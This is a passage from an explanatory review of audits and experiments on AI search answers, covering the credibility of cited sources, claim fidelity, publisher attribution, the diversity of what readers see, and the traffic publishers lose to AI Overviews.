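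That advantage may be smaller for specialised questions. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compares questions about famous brands, such as Nike and Adidas, with questions about specialised products, such as two kinds of coffee maker. For the specialised products, AI services relied on a concentrated set of shared sources, which were no closer to Google's results than the sources they used for famous brands.

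All these figures count citations, which may have little relation to the sites people visit. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) instead measures the concentration of visits with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which, like the effective number of sources, is calculated from squared shares. It reports no evidence that individual households' visits through ChatGPT were less concentrated than their visits through conventional search.

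### Do researchers see the same sources as users?

Many researchers collect answers through an API because it is easier than automating a website, but users of the website may see different sources. Alipour and colleagues received no links to X from the APIs for GPT, Gemini and Perplexity, even when they asked for X to be included. On Perplexity's website, 12.13% of the sources came from X without any such request. The gap is probably smaller for most other subjects, because the blockchain companies in the study depend heavily on X for publicity.

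Allaham and Diakopoulos used the services' websites for this reason, which may partly explain why they found many more sources per ChatGPT answer than Chen and Koudas did. Liu and colleagues also used the website and found an average of 12.6 sources, while Huang and colleagues received only 3.2 from GPT-4o-mini through the API.

However, factors other than the API could also explain the lower numbers. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT's website in the summer of 2025, and their totals work out to only about 3.7 sources per query. The model, the date and the type of question also affect the count, and none of these studies varied them one at a time.

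Some findings about chatbots are therefore less certain than they look. For example, *Answer Bubbles* found almost no social media among GPT-4o-mini's sources, but this may be specific to that model or its API, and ChatGPT users may see more of it.

The evidence on AI Overviews is more reliable in this respect because the main audits collected the results page that Google shows to users. Grossman and colleagues' check with a signed-in browser supports that method.

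## Can the cited sources be trusted, and do they support the answer?

A citation in a generated answer can fail in four ways:

- The source is weak. In the boxing example from Grossman and colleagues, the only cited page that named Jake Paul as the winner was a satirical Facebook post.
- The source does not support the claim. Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview which stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. The cited pages described a loop around the Moon that never enters orbit.
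- The wrong publisher gets the credit. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that Perplexity linked to an unofficial copy of a Texas Tribune story, even though the two organisations had a partnership.
- A source gets no credit. A system might read ten pages and link to five of them. The other five publishers receive nothing, even if their work shaped the answer.

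An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. It can repeat a satirical post accurately, or misread an excellent report.

### Are the sources less credible than search results?

Two audits of AI Overviews disagree about how credible the cited sources are. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited fewer highly credible sites and more sites of low credibility than organic results did. Xu and colleagues found that the sources in overviews were more credible on average than the links on the rest of the first page.

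In a third audit, Grossman and colleagues found little difference between AI Overviews and organic results. In searches for information about American politicians, 11.4% of the sources in AI Overviews had a questionable rating, compared with 10.6% of organic results and 15.0% of Gemini's sources.

Grossman's team and Aral's both used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that classes the credibility of news sources as high, medium or low. Both teams merged the medium and low classes. But a medium rating means a source is sometimes inaccurate or not very open about itself, while a low rating covers sites that promote conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. In the searches about politicians, only 0.5% of overview sources and 0.2% of organic results had a low rating, so nearly all the "questionable" sources were medium.

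Many sites had no rating. Media Bias/Fact Check rated about half the sources in the politician searches. In the worldwide audit by Aral and colleagues, it rated 18.7% of the domains in overviews and 20.8% of those in organic results. Their finding therefore leaves out about four-fifths of the domains.

Xu and colleagues used a continuous score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.000, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. A continuous score can distinguish between two respectable newspapers that would probably fall in the same class in a three-class system.

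However, an average can hide a few very bad sources. Suppose one answer cites ten sites that each score 0.70, and another cites nine that score 0.77 and one that scores 0.10. The second answer has a slightly higher average, but a count of low-rated sources would make it look worse.

The type of score is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, though. Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and then with a third set of ratings, and overviews still scored higher both times. A fourth measure, which uses links between news sites, showed no significant difference.

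The choice of links matters more. Aral and colleagues compared overviews with organic results. Xu and colleagues compared them with every link on the first page, half of which led to social media and video platforms. They also tried smaller sets of links:

| Links compared with the overview | Average score of overview sources | Average score of those links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
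| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

*The overview scores vary slightly because each row includes a different set of queries.*

The overviews' advantage in credibility comes from comparing them with links far down the results page, which few people open. The first few links are slightly more credible than the average overview source, though this comparison is a little unfair to overviews because it compares only the most prominent links with every citation in the overview, including those readers must click to see.

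The queries differed too. About half of the searches by Xu and colleagues were about sport, where the first page is full of social media posts. A search for a member of Congress is more likely to return official pages. Grossman and colleagues found that overviews cited congress.gov less often than it appeared in organic results, and cited *The New York Times*, Politico and the Associated Press more often than those outlets appeared there. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the reader wants a voting record or an independent account of it.

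The sources in AI Overviews seem about as credible overall as the organic results near the top of the page. The evidence comes mostly from American searches and from sites well known enough to have a rating.

### Pages written by AI

A site's rating is also a poor guide to individual pages. The satirical boxing post would get the same score as almost anything else on Facebook. A rating can't show whether a person or a language model wrote the page, either.

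For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos collected the text of 19,154 pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had cited. They ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged about 16% of the pages. The share was about 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

The true share could be higher. Pangram correctly classified 200 texts by people and 200 by language models, but it missed 31% of 105 recent articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, assuming AI wrote all 105. It might also flag a page whose human author used AI only to tidy the prose. The researchers looked for a statement about AI use on 200 of the flagged pages and found none, so they could not confirm the results that way.

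An AI-written page can still be accurate. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical research. Another 28 came from factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool" with a warning to visitors that "Accuracy is hard." When a generated answer cites an AI-written page, a reader may take their agreement as independent confirmation, although both texts came from language models and may share a mistake.

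About 97% of the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most cited sites. A service that draws on many little-known sites may therefore pick up more AI-written material. The audit did not include ordinary search results, so it cannot show whether a list of links would have been better.

### How researchers check an answer against its sources

To measure claim fidelity, researchers usually split an answer into single claims, because one sentence can contain several facts and the sources may support only some of them. Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to rewrite each overview as a list of statements that make sense on their own and to remove repetition.

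One of their examples is an overview about the 2026 draft of the National Football League, where American football teams pick new players. The model turned it into 13 claims, including "The 2026 NFL Draft is a three-day event" and "The 2026 NFL Draft will be broadcast on ABC." The overview also listed the channel ESPN, but the model left that out. Such omissions were typical. Two people checked the claims from 100 overviews and found that fewer than 2% were faulty, but that the model had missed about 17% of the facts.

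The model then compared each claim with the text of every page that the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | Cited pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
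| Ambiguous | Cited pages disagree | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (another page gave 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | 7.0% |

The last three labels count as unsupported. Of 98,020 claims in 7,491 overviews, 11.0% were unsupported: 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page, and 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. The average overview had between one and two unsupported claims. Two people checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 98.

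Some features of the method make overviews look worse than they are. The researchers did not collect text from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit or similar platforms, so they would count a claim that came from a video as omitted. If those platforms supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Support was also low in the climate category, at 48% of claims, mainly because the weather forecasts on the cited pages had changed before the researchers saved the pages.

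The method is also lenient because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. A reader who opened that link might not find the claim there.

Support also varied less between topics than these problems suggest. After the researchers removed searches for live information, such as school closures, the share of claims with support was between 85.9% and 94.8% in 18 of the 19 topics. Health had the highest share, but that was based on only 74 overviews.

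Better sources would not necessarily raise these rates, because Xu and colleagues found little relationship between a source's credibility and how well it supported the claims. A model can add a detail from its training or merge two facts incorrectly, whether the source is Reuters or a fan site.

A source can support a false claim, as the satirical post did for the statement that Jake Paul had won. An unsupported claim can also be true. AXS, for example, may well sell Coachella tickets even though none of the cited pages mentioned it. Claim fidelity is a useful measure of whether a reader could check the answer with the sources provided, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

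An answer can also state facts correctly but with too much certainty. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up about 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews, 1.5% in answers from GPT-4o-mini with search, and 2.5% in its answers without search. They did not compare the answers with the cited pages, so the result does not prove that the overviews removed caution found in the sources. Checks that split an answer into separate claims could easily miss such a loss of caution.

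### Have generated answers become more faithful since 2023?

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, 2023), an early audit of four services, produced a much worse figure. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements in the answers, according to Huang and colleagues. Grossman and colleagues cite another of the audit's findings, that 25% of citations did not support the sentence they accompanied.

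The figures of 48.5% unsupported in 2023 and 11.0% in 2026 do not establish a decline, because the audits tested different services with different queries, and AI Overviews did not yet exist in 2023. The audits also used different units: Liu and colleagues checked whether a statement was fully supported by its own citations, while Xu and colleagues checked whether a single claim was supported by any page in the overview.

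The share found to be unsupported can differ greatly depending on whether a study counts individual claims or whole answers. In the data from Xu and colleagues, 11.0% of claims were unsupported, but 58.1% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical answers in which about 30% of claims from even a leading system were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

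Generated answers may well have become more faithful to their sources. To find out, researchers would need to run the same queries on the same services every year and score the answers the same way.

### Does the right publisher get the credit?

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well AI services identify news articles. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight services, making 1,600 queries. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

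The services answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to CJR, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, credited the wrong source 115 out of 200 times. Grok 3 often invented web addresses, and 154 of its citations led to error pages.

Some of these problems came from copies of articles. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT still cited a version of a *USA Today* article on Yahoo News. A publisher can therefore lose credit to a site that carries a copy, or have its work appear in answers even if it wants to stay out of them.

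Licensing agreements did not reliably help. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, although the paper's owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI. It gave no web address for the one it identified.

Few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt to its source, so the 60% figure does not mean that most citations in everyday answers are wrong. Publishers had also blocked the services from reading some of the articles. The researchers still expected a service to report when it could not find an article, but every service except Microsoft's Copilot was more likely to give a wrong answer.

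A larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), used more typical questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran it with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" Journalists then judged about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them (DW, 2025).

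AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sourcing, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Sourcing problems include missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so the 31% figure combines several of the four failures.

Gemini accounted for much of the total. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. A combined figure for AI assistants can therefore misrepresent any one of them.

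The journalists may have been stricter than ordinary readers, and the broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their work. But the journalists did not know which company's assistant they were judging, so this interest is unlikely to explain the differences between assistants.

There were also signs of improvement. An earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers, while ASIS reports 37% for the later study. The 37% presumably covers only comparable questions, since the later study's overall rate was 45%.

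Companies have since replaced the models that the Tow Center and EBU tested. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue their research on a rolling basis, but newer tests have addressed different questions. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes one by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They gave six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on propaganda. One of the questions was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

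The chatbots challenged the false claims more often than the search engines did. This is an advantage of generated answers, because a list of links may just match the words of a misleading question. However, the result only covers whether an answer corrects a falsehood, and a chatbot could do that well while crediting the wrong newspaper.

### Pages that a system reads but does not cite

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, tried to measure how often services use a page without crediting it. They analysed 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, taken from a website where people compare two models. They defined each answer's attribution gap as the number of relevant pages in the model's search log minus the number of pages the answer cited.

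| Median per answer | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the search log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Gemini and Sonar each left about three relevant pages uncited in a typical answer, according to an estimate that accounts for the answers' topic and length.

GPT-4o's perfect score is probably misleading because OpenAI seemed to remove pages from the log that the answer did not cite, which would automatically make the gap close to zero. About 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited were also missing from its log, another sign that the log was incomplete.

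Strauss and colleagues found no citations in 92% of Gemini's answers, but other audits found that Gemini typically cited seven to ten pages. Strauss and colleagues counted only links and numbered references within the text, so they would have missed a list of sources outside it. Gemini also answered 34% of the questions without any recorded search, so it had no page to cite in those cases.

The gap does not show that a model used every uncited page. As in the lawn example, some of those pages may have added nothing to the answer, and others may have repeated a fact from a page that the answer linked to.

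Strauss and colleagues treat the gap as a form of exploitation. Their strongest evidence that companies could reduce it is a comparison of models on identical questions. For each additional page a model read, it added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on the model and its settings. A system that reads ten more pages would therefore add about two to five citations. This range suggests the number of citations is largely a design choice.

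Conversely, some pages receive a link but contribute little. Besides forums, Huang and colleagues found this for pages with a negative tone, which scored 13.8 percentage points below the average for sources in the same AI Overview. Pages from the educational site Khan Academy scored 31.1 points below, though there were only 21 of them. The scoring method tends to give long pages higher scores, which may again explain part of this.

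If both problems are common, citations are an unreliable record of where an answer came from, because they can leave out pages that shaped the text and include pages that barely influenced it.

### Would a link for every claim help?

Aral and colleagues propose that every significant claim should have its own citation that links directly to the relevant passage. Google already does part of this. Some links in AI Overviews include text from the cited page, which lets a browser jump to that passage.

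Such links would help most when a source does not support a claim. A reader could see within seconds that the article about Artemis II describes a flyby. If the system found no passage that supports a claim, it could remove the claim or leave it visibly unlinked. At present, a paragraph with several links at the end can make all its sentences look equally well supported.

Claim-level links would do less about the other failures. A link to the exact words of a satirical post still leads to satire, and a precise link to a copied article still credits the wrong publisher. Claim-level links could help more publishers get credit, but only if the system links to the pages it used to write the answer rather than pages it found afterwards.

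The number of links could become a problem too. An average AI Overview contains about 13 claims. If every claim had its own link, each link might be easier to ignore, and publishers could get fewer clicks instead of more. The audits did not test this. An experiment could settle it by showing people the same answer with different numbers of links and recording which ones they open.

Links also protect only the readers who open them. Aral and colleagues cite an experiment in which references raised people's trust in an answer even when the references were wrong. More links could therefore make a bad answer more persuasive to readers who never open them.

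Search companies could do some of the checking themselves. Xu and colleagues used an ordinary language model and the text of the cited pages to detect unsupported claims. Google has both, and could run a similar check before showing an answer and remove claims that fail, although this would add cost and delay.

Uncredited use needs a different remedy, because readers cannot check a page they do not know about. Strauss and colleagues want companies to provide a standard record of the pages a system retrieves and the pages it cites. Publishers and researchers could then compare the two lists without guessing what a company has removed from its logs.

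## Do readers of generated answers see a narrower range of information?

Exposure diversity, the variety of information people see, depends on what a generated answer contains and what its readers read afterward, so it can't be measured by counting the answer's sources. An AI Overview on rent control could cite nine economists and include only the arguments against it, while another could cite a single encyclopedia article and explain both sides.

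### Variety for one person and for everyone

A narrower range of information could mean that a single answer contains fewer views, that one person comes across fewer topics in a week, or that more of a population's attention goes to the same handful of stories. A change in one of these does not imply a change in the others.

Suppose four people each read about a different topic: housing, tennis, vaccines and the war in Sudan. Then a new search tool leads all four to read about housing and vaccines instead. Each person now reads about two topics rather than one, but the group covers only two rather than four, and everyone has something in common to discuss.

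Whether this counts as narrowing depends on which outcome is the concern. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for the fear that personalised algorithms would separate people by showing them different information. The four people are better off by that standard, but not if the concern is that everyone will end up reading the same few things.

### Variety inside an answer

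Aral and colleagues compared AI Overviews with ordinary results using a score they call response variety. They split each overview into sentences or bullet points, and each results page into its snippets. A language model turned every piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average distance between pieces:

V = average of [1 − cos(a, b)] over all pairs of pieces a and b

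If an overview has three sentences, and the distances between them are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its score is 0.3.

AI Overviews scored lower than ordinary results in every topic category. Writing style could have caused this, since one model writes a whole overview while a results page has many authors. To check, the researchers had another model paraphrase both kinds of text for a quarter of the queries, and the gap grew. The overviews also scored lower with a different embedding model.

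The finding seems solid as a description of the text, but low variety can mean that an answer stays on topic. A search for how long to boil an egg might return snippets about kitchen timers and salmonella, which raise the page's variety score without helping the cook. Embeddings also capture a sentence's subject better than the stance it takes, as in the comparison of Baidu with Google, so an answer that explains a disagreement can still score low. Finally, snippets are only what people see before they click. Someone who opens an article then reads one author's text, which may be no more varied than an overview.

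Aral and colleagues also found that overviews cited fewer left-leaning sites and more centrist and right-leaning ones than organic results did, though most of the domains had no political rating. Trielli and Diakopoulos had found mostly left-leaning sources in Google's news box, so this shift might make the mix more even.

For a reader who stops after the first line, the opening matters more than the average variety of the text. A third of the AI Overviews that Grossman and colleagues collected on debate questions opened with yes or no, compared with only 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The questions included whether armies should use robots and whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming. Google makes both products with Gemini models, so opening with a verdict looks like a design choice that Google could change.

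Some of those overviews may have explained the other side further down. The set also included questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, where people disagree about whether an even-handed answer is appropriate. The audit did not record how often the first organic result took a side, so we don't know whether someone reading the search results would have seen a more balanced opening.

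Wording can also close off possibilities, as when "coffee may protect the liver" becomes "coffee protects the liver". Huang and colleagues found that, compared with GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, tentative words were 40% rarer in its answers with search and 60% rarer in AI Overviews. Words of certainty, such as "always", also became rarer with search, but by less, so there were 49 for every 100 tentative words, up from 39 without search.

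A model without search is a problematic baseline because it has no source to check its memory against, so it has good reason to hedge. Dropping the hedge once it has a source may be correct. The 60% figure also compares a Google product with an OpenAI model, so it combines the effect of searching with differences between the companies.

The cited pages provide somewhat better evidence. Huang and colleagues found that pages with words of certainty or causal words, such as "because", supported more of the answer than other pages cited beside them. Highly subjective pages supported 2 to 3 percentage points less. Confident pages may therefore influence the text more. But a long page is more likely to contain any given word, and the scoring method favours long pages.

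### The questions people ask

A page of links often includes things the person did not ask about. A chatbot mostly responds to the question, so someone who asks only for arguments on their own side may never come across opposing ones.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao tested this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024). Participants prepared essays on controversial questions, such as whether sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration authorities, should receive federal funding. *ConSearcher* (2026), a later paper on search in online communities, reports that, compared with web search, conversational search increased selective exposure, the habit of seeking information that fits one's existing opinion, and made opinions more polarised. A model biased toward the user's own view could make the problem worse. The researchers built their own search system with the models of the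 time, so the experiments are better evidence that these effects can occur than of how often they occur now.

A newer experiment, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), found narrower searching even in a non-political task. Participants looked for live events in three categories: music, sports, and arts and theatre. Those who used a chat tool searched an average of 1.10 categories, compared with 1.87 for those who used filters and 1.62 for those who used a hybrid of the two. Chat users also made more searches for things the catalogue did not contain.

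A likely reason is that people can see what is available from filters but have to guess with an empty chat box. AI Overviews are probably closer to the hybrid, because the links are still on the page. AI Mode is closer to the chat tool.

### The Washington Post experiment

The most detailed evidence from real readers suggests the opposite. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before it launched its AI search tool to the public. The Post assigned readers to one of two groups the first time they searched the site. The 26,639 readers in the control group saw ordinary search results. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of results below a generated answer that cited up to five Post articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

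The researchers used a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content, to describe 370,654 archived articles in terms of 58 news topics. An article could be 60% about one topic and 40% about another. They gave each generated answer the average topic percentages of the articles it cited. They defined "shared information" as the 14 topics that the most control readers had read about.

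| | Links only | Links and answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per reader | 1.75 | 2.26 | +29% |
| Articles read per search | 0.78 | 0.64 | −18% |
| Articles read per reader | 1.36 | 1.44 | +6% |
| Articles and answers per reader | 1.36 | 2.48 | +82% |
| Shared information per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 | +69% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | +21% |
| Effective number of topics for the whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 | +5% |

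*The article figures include only articles with topic estimates.*

The effective number of topics comes from a formula based on Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each topic's share of what someone consumed. Four equal topics give a value of four with both this formula and the one based on squared shares. The entropy version weights small shares slightly more, so shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 2.8 instead of 2.6.

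Readers with generated answers consumed more in total, which allowed them to see more of what other people were reading and also read about a wider range of topics. The ten most popular topics made up 36.7% of a typical reader's consumption in this group, compared with 40.7% in the control group.

With a generated answer, the share of searches followed by another search rose from 10% to 22%, and the share followed by a click on an ordinary result fell from 53% to 32%. Another 14% of searches led to an article that the answer cited. About 21% of searches ended the visit, with or without a generated answer. People may have searched again because the answer made them curious, or because it did not tell them what they wanted to know.

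### Does an answer on the screen count as reading?

Most of the gain depends on counting an answer as soon as it appears. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, the effective number of topics per reader was 4.58 in the control group and 4.61 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Generated answers supplied 98% of the increase in shared information.

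Each answer also counted as a whole article, although it was far shorter. Answers made up 42% of what their readers consumed by this count, but only about 6% of the words. Consumption rose by 82% by this count, but by 14% when measured in words. When the researchers counted an answer as half an article, the increase in shared information dropped to about 35%, and the gain in topics per reader fell from 0.97 to 0.61.

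The way the researchers assigned topics probably makes the answers look more varied. An answer that cites five articles gets the average of all their topics, even if most of its sentences come from one article, which would usually cover fewer topics. When the researchers refitted the topic model from a different random starting point, the gain per reader was only 0.32 topics.

The comparison of topics per reader also excludes anyone with fewer than two articles or answers. That keeps 30% of the control group but 61% of the other group, because people in the other group could qualify by seeing answers without opening anything. The two sets of readers may therefore differ in how interested they were in the news.

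Similarly, the overlap between readers increased mostly because more of them had consumed something. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two readers' topics was 0.026 in the control group and 0.068 among readers with generated answers. But a pair scored zero if either person had consumed nothing, which was true of about 40% of control readers and 11% of those with answers. Among pairs in which both people had consumed something, the averages work out to roughly 0.070 and 0.086.

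However, readers can also learn from the answers themselves, for example by reading three sentences about a court ruling without opening an article. Readers in the answer group spent 74 seconds on search pages per search, compared with 60 in the control group, which suggests that many of them read at least part of the answers.

The articles people opened are also some evidence against narrowing. For a typical reader, the share of opened articles that were on the ten most popular topics fell from 40.7% to 38.1%. The researchers could not find the reason. Readers with generated answers did not search for less popular topics, and for the same query, the cited articles were on topics about as popular as those in the ordinary results. However, the researchers had the lists of articles for only a minority of searches.

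The random assignment is also somewhat uncertain. The Post said it assigned readers without regard to their characteristics, but it did not disclose the code or the intended proportions, and the share of new readers who received answers varied from day to day. The two groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this barely changed the results. The experiment also covered the final weeks of a presidential election, but the main findings held when the researchers left out political topics.

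A more basic limit is that the measure counts topics rather than viewpoints. An article for tariffs and an article against them count as the same topic, so a reader who saw only one side could score as well as someone who saw both. Every article also came from one newspaper, the Post, whose editors had already decided what to cover and how, so a reader could see more topics without reading anything from outside the Post.

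On the open web, a search company chooses among many publishers, and the sources may disagree much more. An extra search on the Post's site can lead to another Post article, but an extra search on Google may only lead to another AI Overview. The 6% increase in articles per reader is therefore weak evidence of what happens to publishers' visits from Google.

### Do people look behind the answer?

Cited sources can widen what a reader sees only if the reader opens them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each in March 2024. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links from previous participants' questions.

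Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. But they used the mouse to check the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%. They tended to give lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because they were already suspicious of them.

In Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), 4,927 American adults rated text from real AI Overviews on nine subjects, including gun control, vaccines and inflation. Invalid or invented references raised trust about as much as correct ones. The difference from Ding's result may come from how obvious the errors were, since a link left over from someone else's question is easier to notice than an invented link on the right subject.

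The effect of references was statistically significant for three of the nine subjects: inflation, jobs that AI might replace, and civilian oversight of the police. The samples for single subjects were smaller, so this does not rule out an effect on the other six. References also led people to click more and spend more time on the results, as supporters of references hope.

Li and Aral also showed some participants the same text presented as an ordinary search result. People trusted the text somewhat less when they believed AI had produced it, although this result was less robust than the others. Among people who saw generated answers, those who trusted them more spent less time examining them.

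Aral and colleagues describe two experiments, published by Spatharioti and colleagues in 2025, in which people using search tools based on language models finished a task in half the time and with fewer searches than people using ordinary search. Their decisions were about as accurate when the model was correct, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. People who run fewer searches also have fewer chances to come across a page that contradicts the answer.

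Highlighting the parts of an answer with low model confidence reduced this over-reliance without slowing people down. But in Li and Aral's test, highlighting lowered trust even when some of the text was marked as high-confidence. Such warnings may prevent some mistakes but also make people doubt good answers.

### Can a summary change what people think?

A summary can change which links matter to readers, even if all the links stay on the page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary, at the top or in the middle, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

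The summaries contained only information already in the headlines and snippets. Everyone had access to the same facts, so any change in opinion came from which facts the summaries selected and emphasized.

Summaries of benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and summaries of harms made them less favourable by 0.27. With effects of this size, about 60% of people who saw a one-sided summary would be further in its direction than the average person who saw only links. Summaries of harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, but summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

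Putting the summary at the top also affected attitudes, but the effect was clear only for harms. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject and on those who trusted AI more.

These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary AI Overview. The researchers told the model to leave out one side, which Google presumably does not. They also did not test a balanced summary, did not let participants open the results, and surveyed them immediately afterwards. Like the biased answers that Epstein, Lee and colleagues tested, the summaries show how a one-sided answer can affect people who may not have thought much about the question.

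It is also unclear whether such effects build up or fade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is about covert persuasion rather than search, but its result is a reason not to estimate the effect of a year of searches by multiplying the effect of one summary by the number of searches.

### What would settle the question?

A decisive test would follow people's own searches on the open web for several weeks. A browser extension could hide generated answers from a random half of the participants. The extension would have to record the text of each answer, how long the answer stayed on screen and which pages people opened. Researchers could then give less weight to a paragraph that someone glanced at than to an article they read to the end.

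Researchers would have to measure viewpoints as well as topics. For each contested question, they could list the main positions in the pages the search engine retrieved, then record which ones appeared in the answer, the snippets and the pages participants opened. A week later, they could ask participants to explain the strongest arguments on each side and say how sure they were of their own view. Their responses would help identify people who saw a caveat but did not take it in.

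The analysis would need to measure the range of positions each person knows separately from the range across the public. If people given generated answers could explain fewer positions than people given links, their own range would have narrowed. If they could explain just as many, but nearly everyone gave the same ones, the public as a whole would have lost variety.

A third group could see answers that the same model wrote from the same pages after being told to begin with the main disagreement. If that removed most of the narrowing, the cause would be the way Google writes its answers, and Google could fix it without going back to a list of links.

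## How much traffic do publishers lose?

Researchers have already run a similar experiment on clicks. In it, AI Overviews cut visits to outside websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared, or about 15% across all searches. Many other published figures, some far higher, come from comparisons that can't separate the effect of the generated answer from the effect of the question asked.

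### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing searches that have an overview with searches that don't may not isolate the overview's effect on traffic, because Google decides which searches get one. The audits found that it picks full questions much more often than short keywords.

People behave differently after these two kinds of search. Someone who types "reddit" wants to visit Reddit and will nearly always click. Someone who asks when the next full moon is might have read the date in a snippet and left, even without an overview. Comparing the two would wrongly count that missing click as a loss caused by the overview.

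Comparing the same websites before and after May 2024, when AI Overviews launched in the United States, avoids this problem, but other things changed over that period too. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) separates news sites' search traffic from their direct traffic, which includes people who type in the address. Both fell after May 2024. Overviews are unlikely to stop people from typing in a newspaper's address, so something else was probably reducing visits as well. Google also updated its ranking system that August.

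### The randomized experiment

Agarwal and Sen avoided both problems by choosing at random who saw the overviews. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome browser extension on their desktop computers. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 entered the study. The researchers excluded 19 people who rate search results for Google because they may not search the way other people do.

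The extension put each person in one of three groups at random:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw no AI Overviews. The extension removed each one and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

Each person took part for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. In the second group, the extension recorded each search for which Google had produced an overview. The researchers could therefore compare searches that triggered an overview in both groups, even though only one group saw it.

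Agarwal and Sen published their results in April 2026 and revised them in June:

| | April version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in the first two groups | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Searches that triggered an overview | 42% | 41% |
| Outside clicks per search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Outside clicks per search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Zero-click searches, overview shown | 72% | 73% |
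| Zero-click searches, overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
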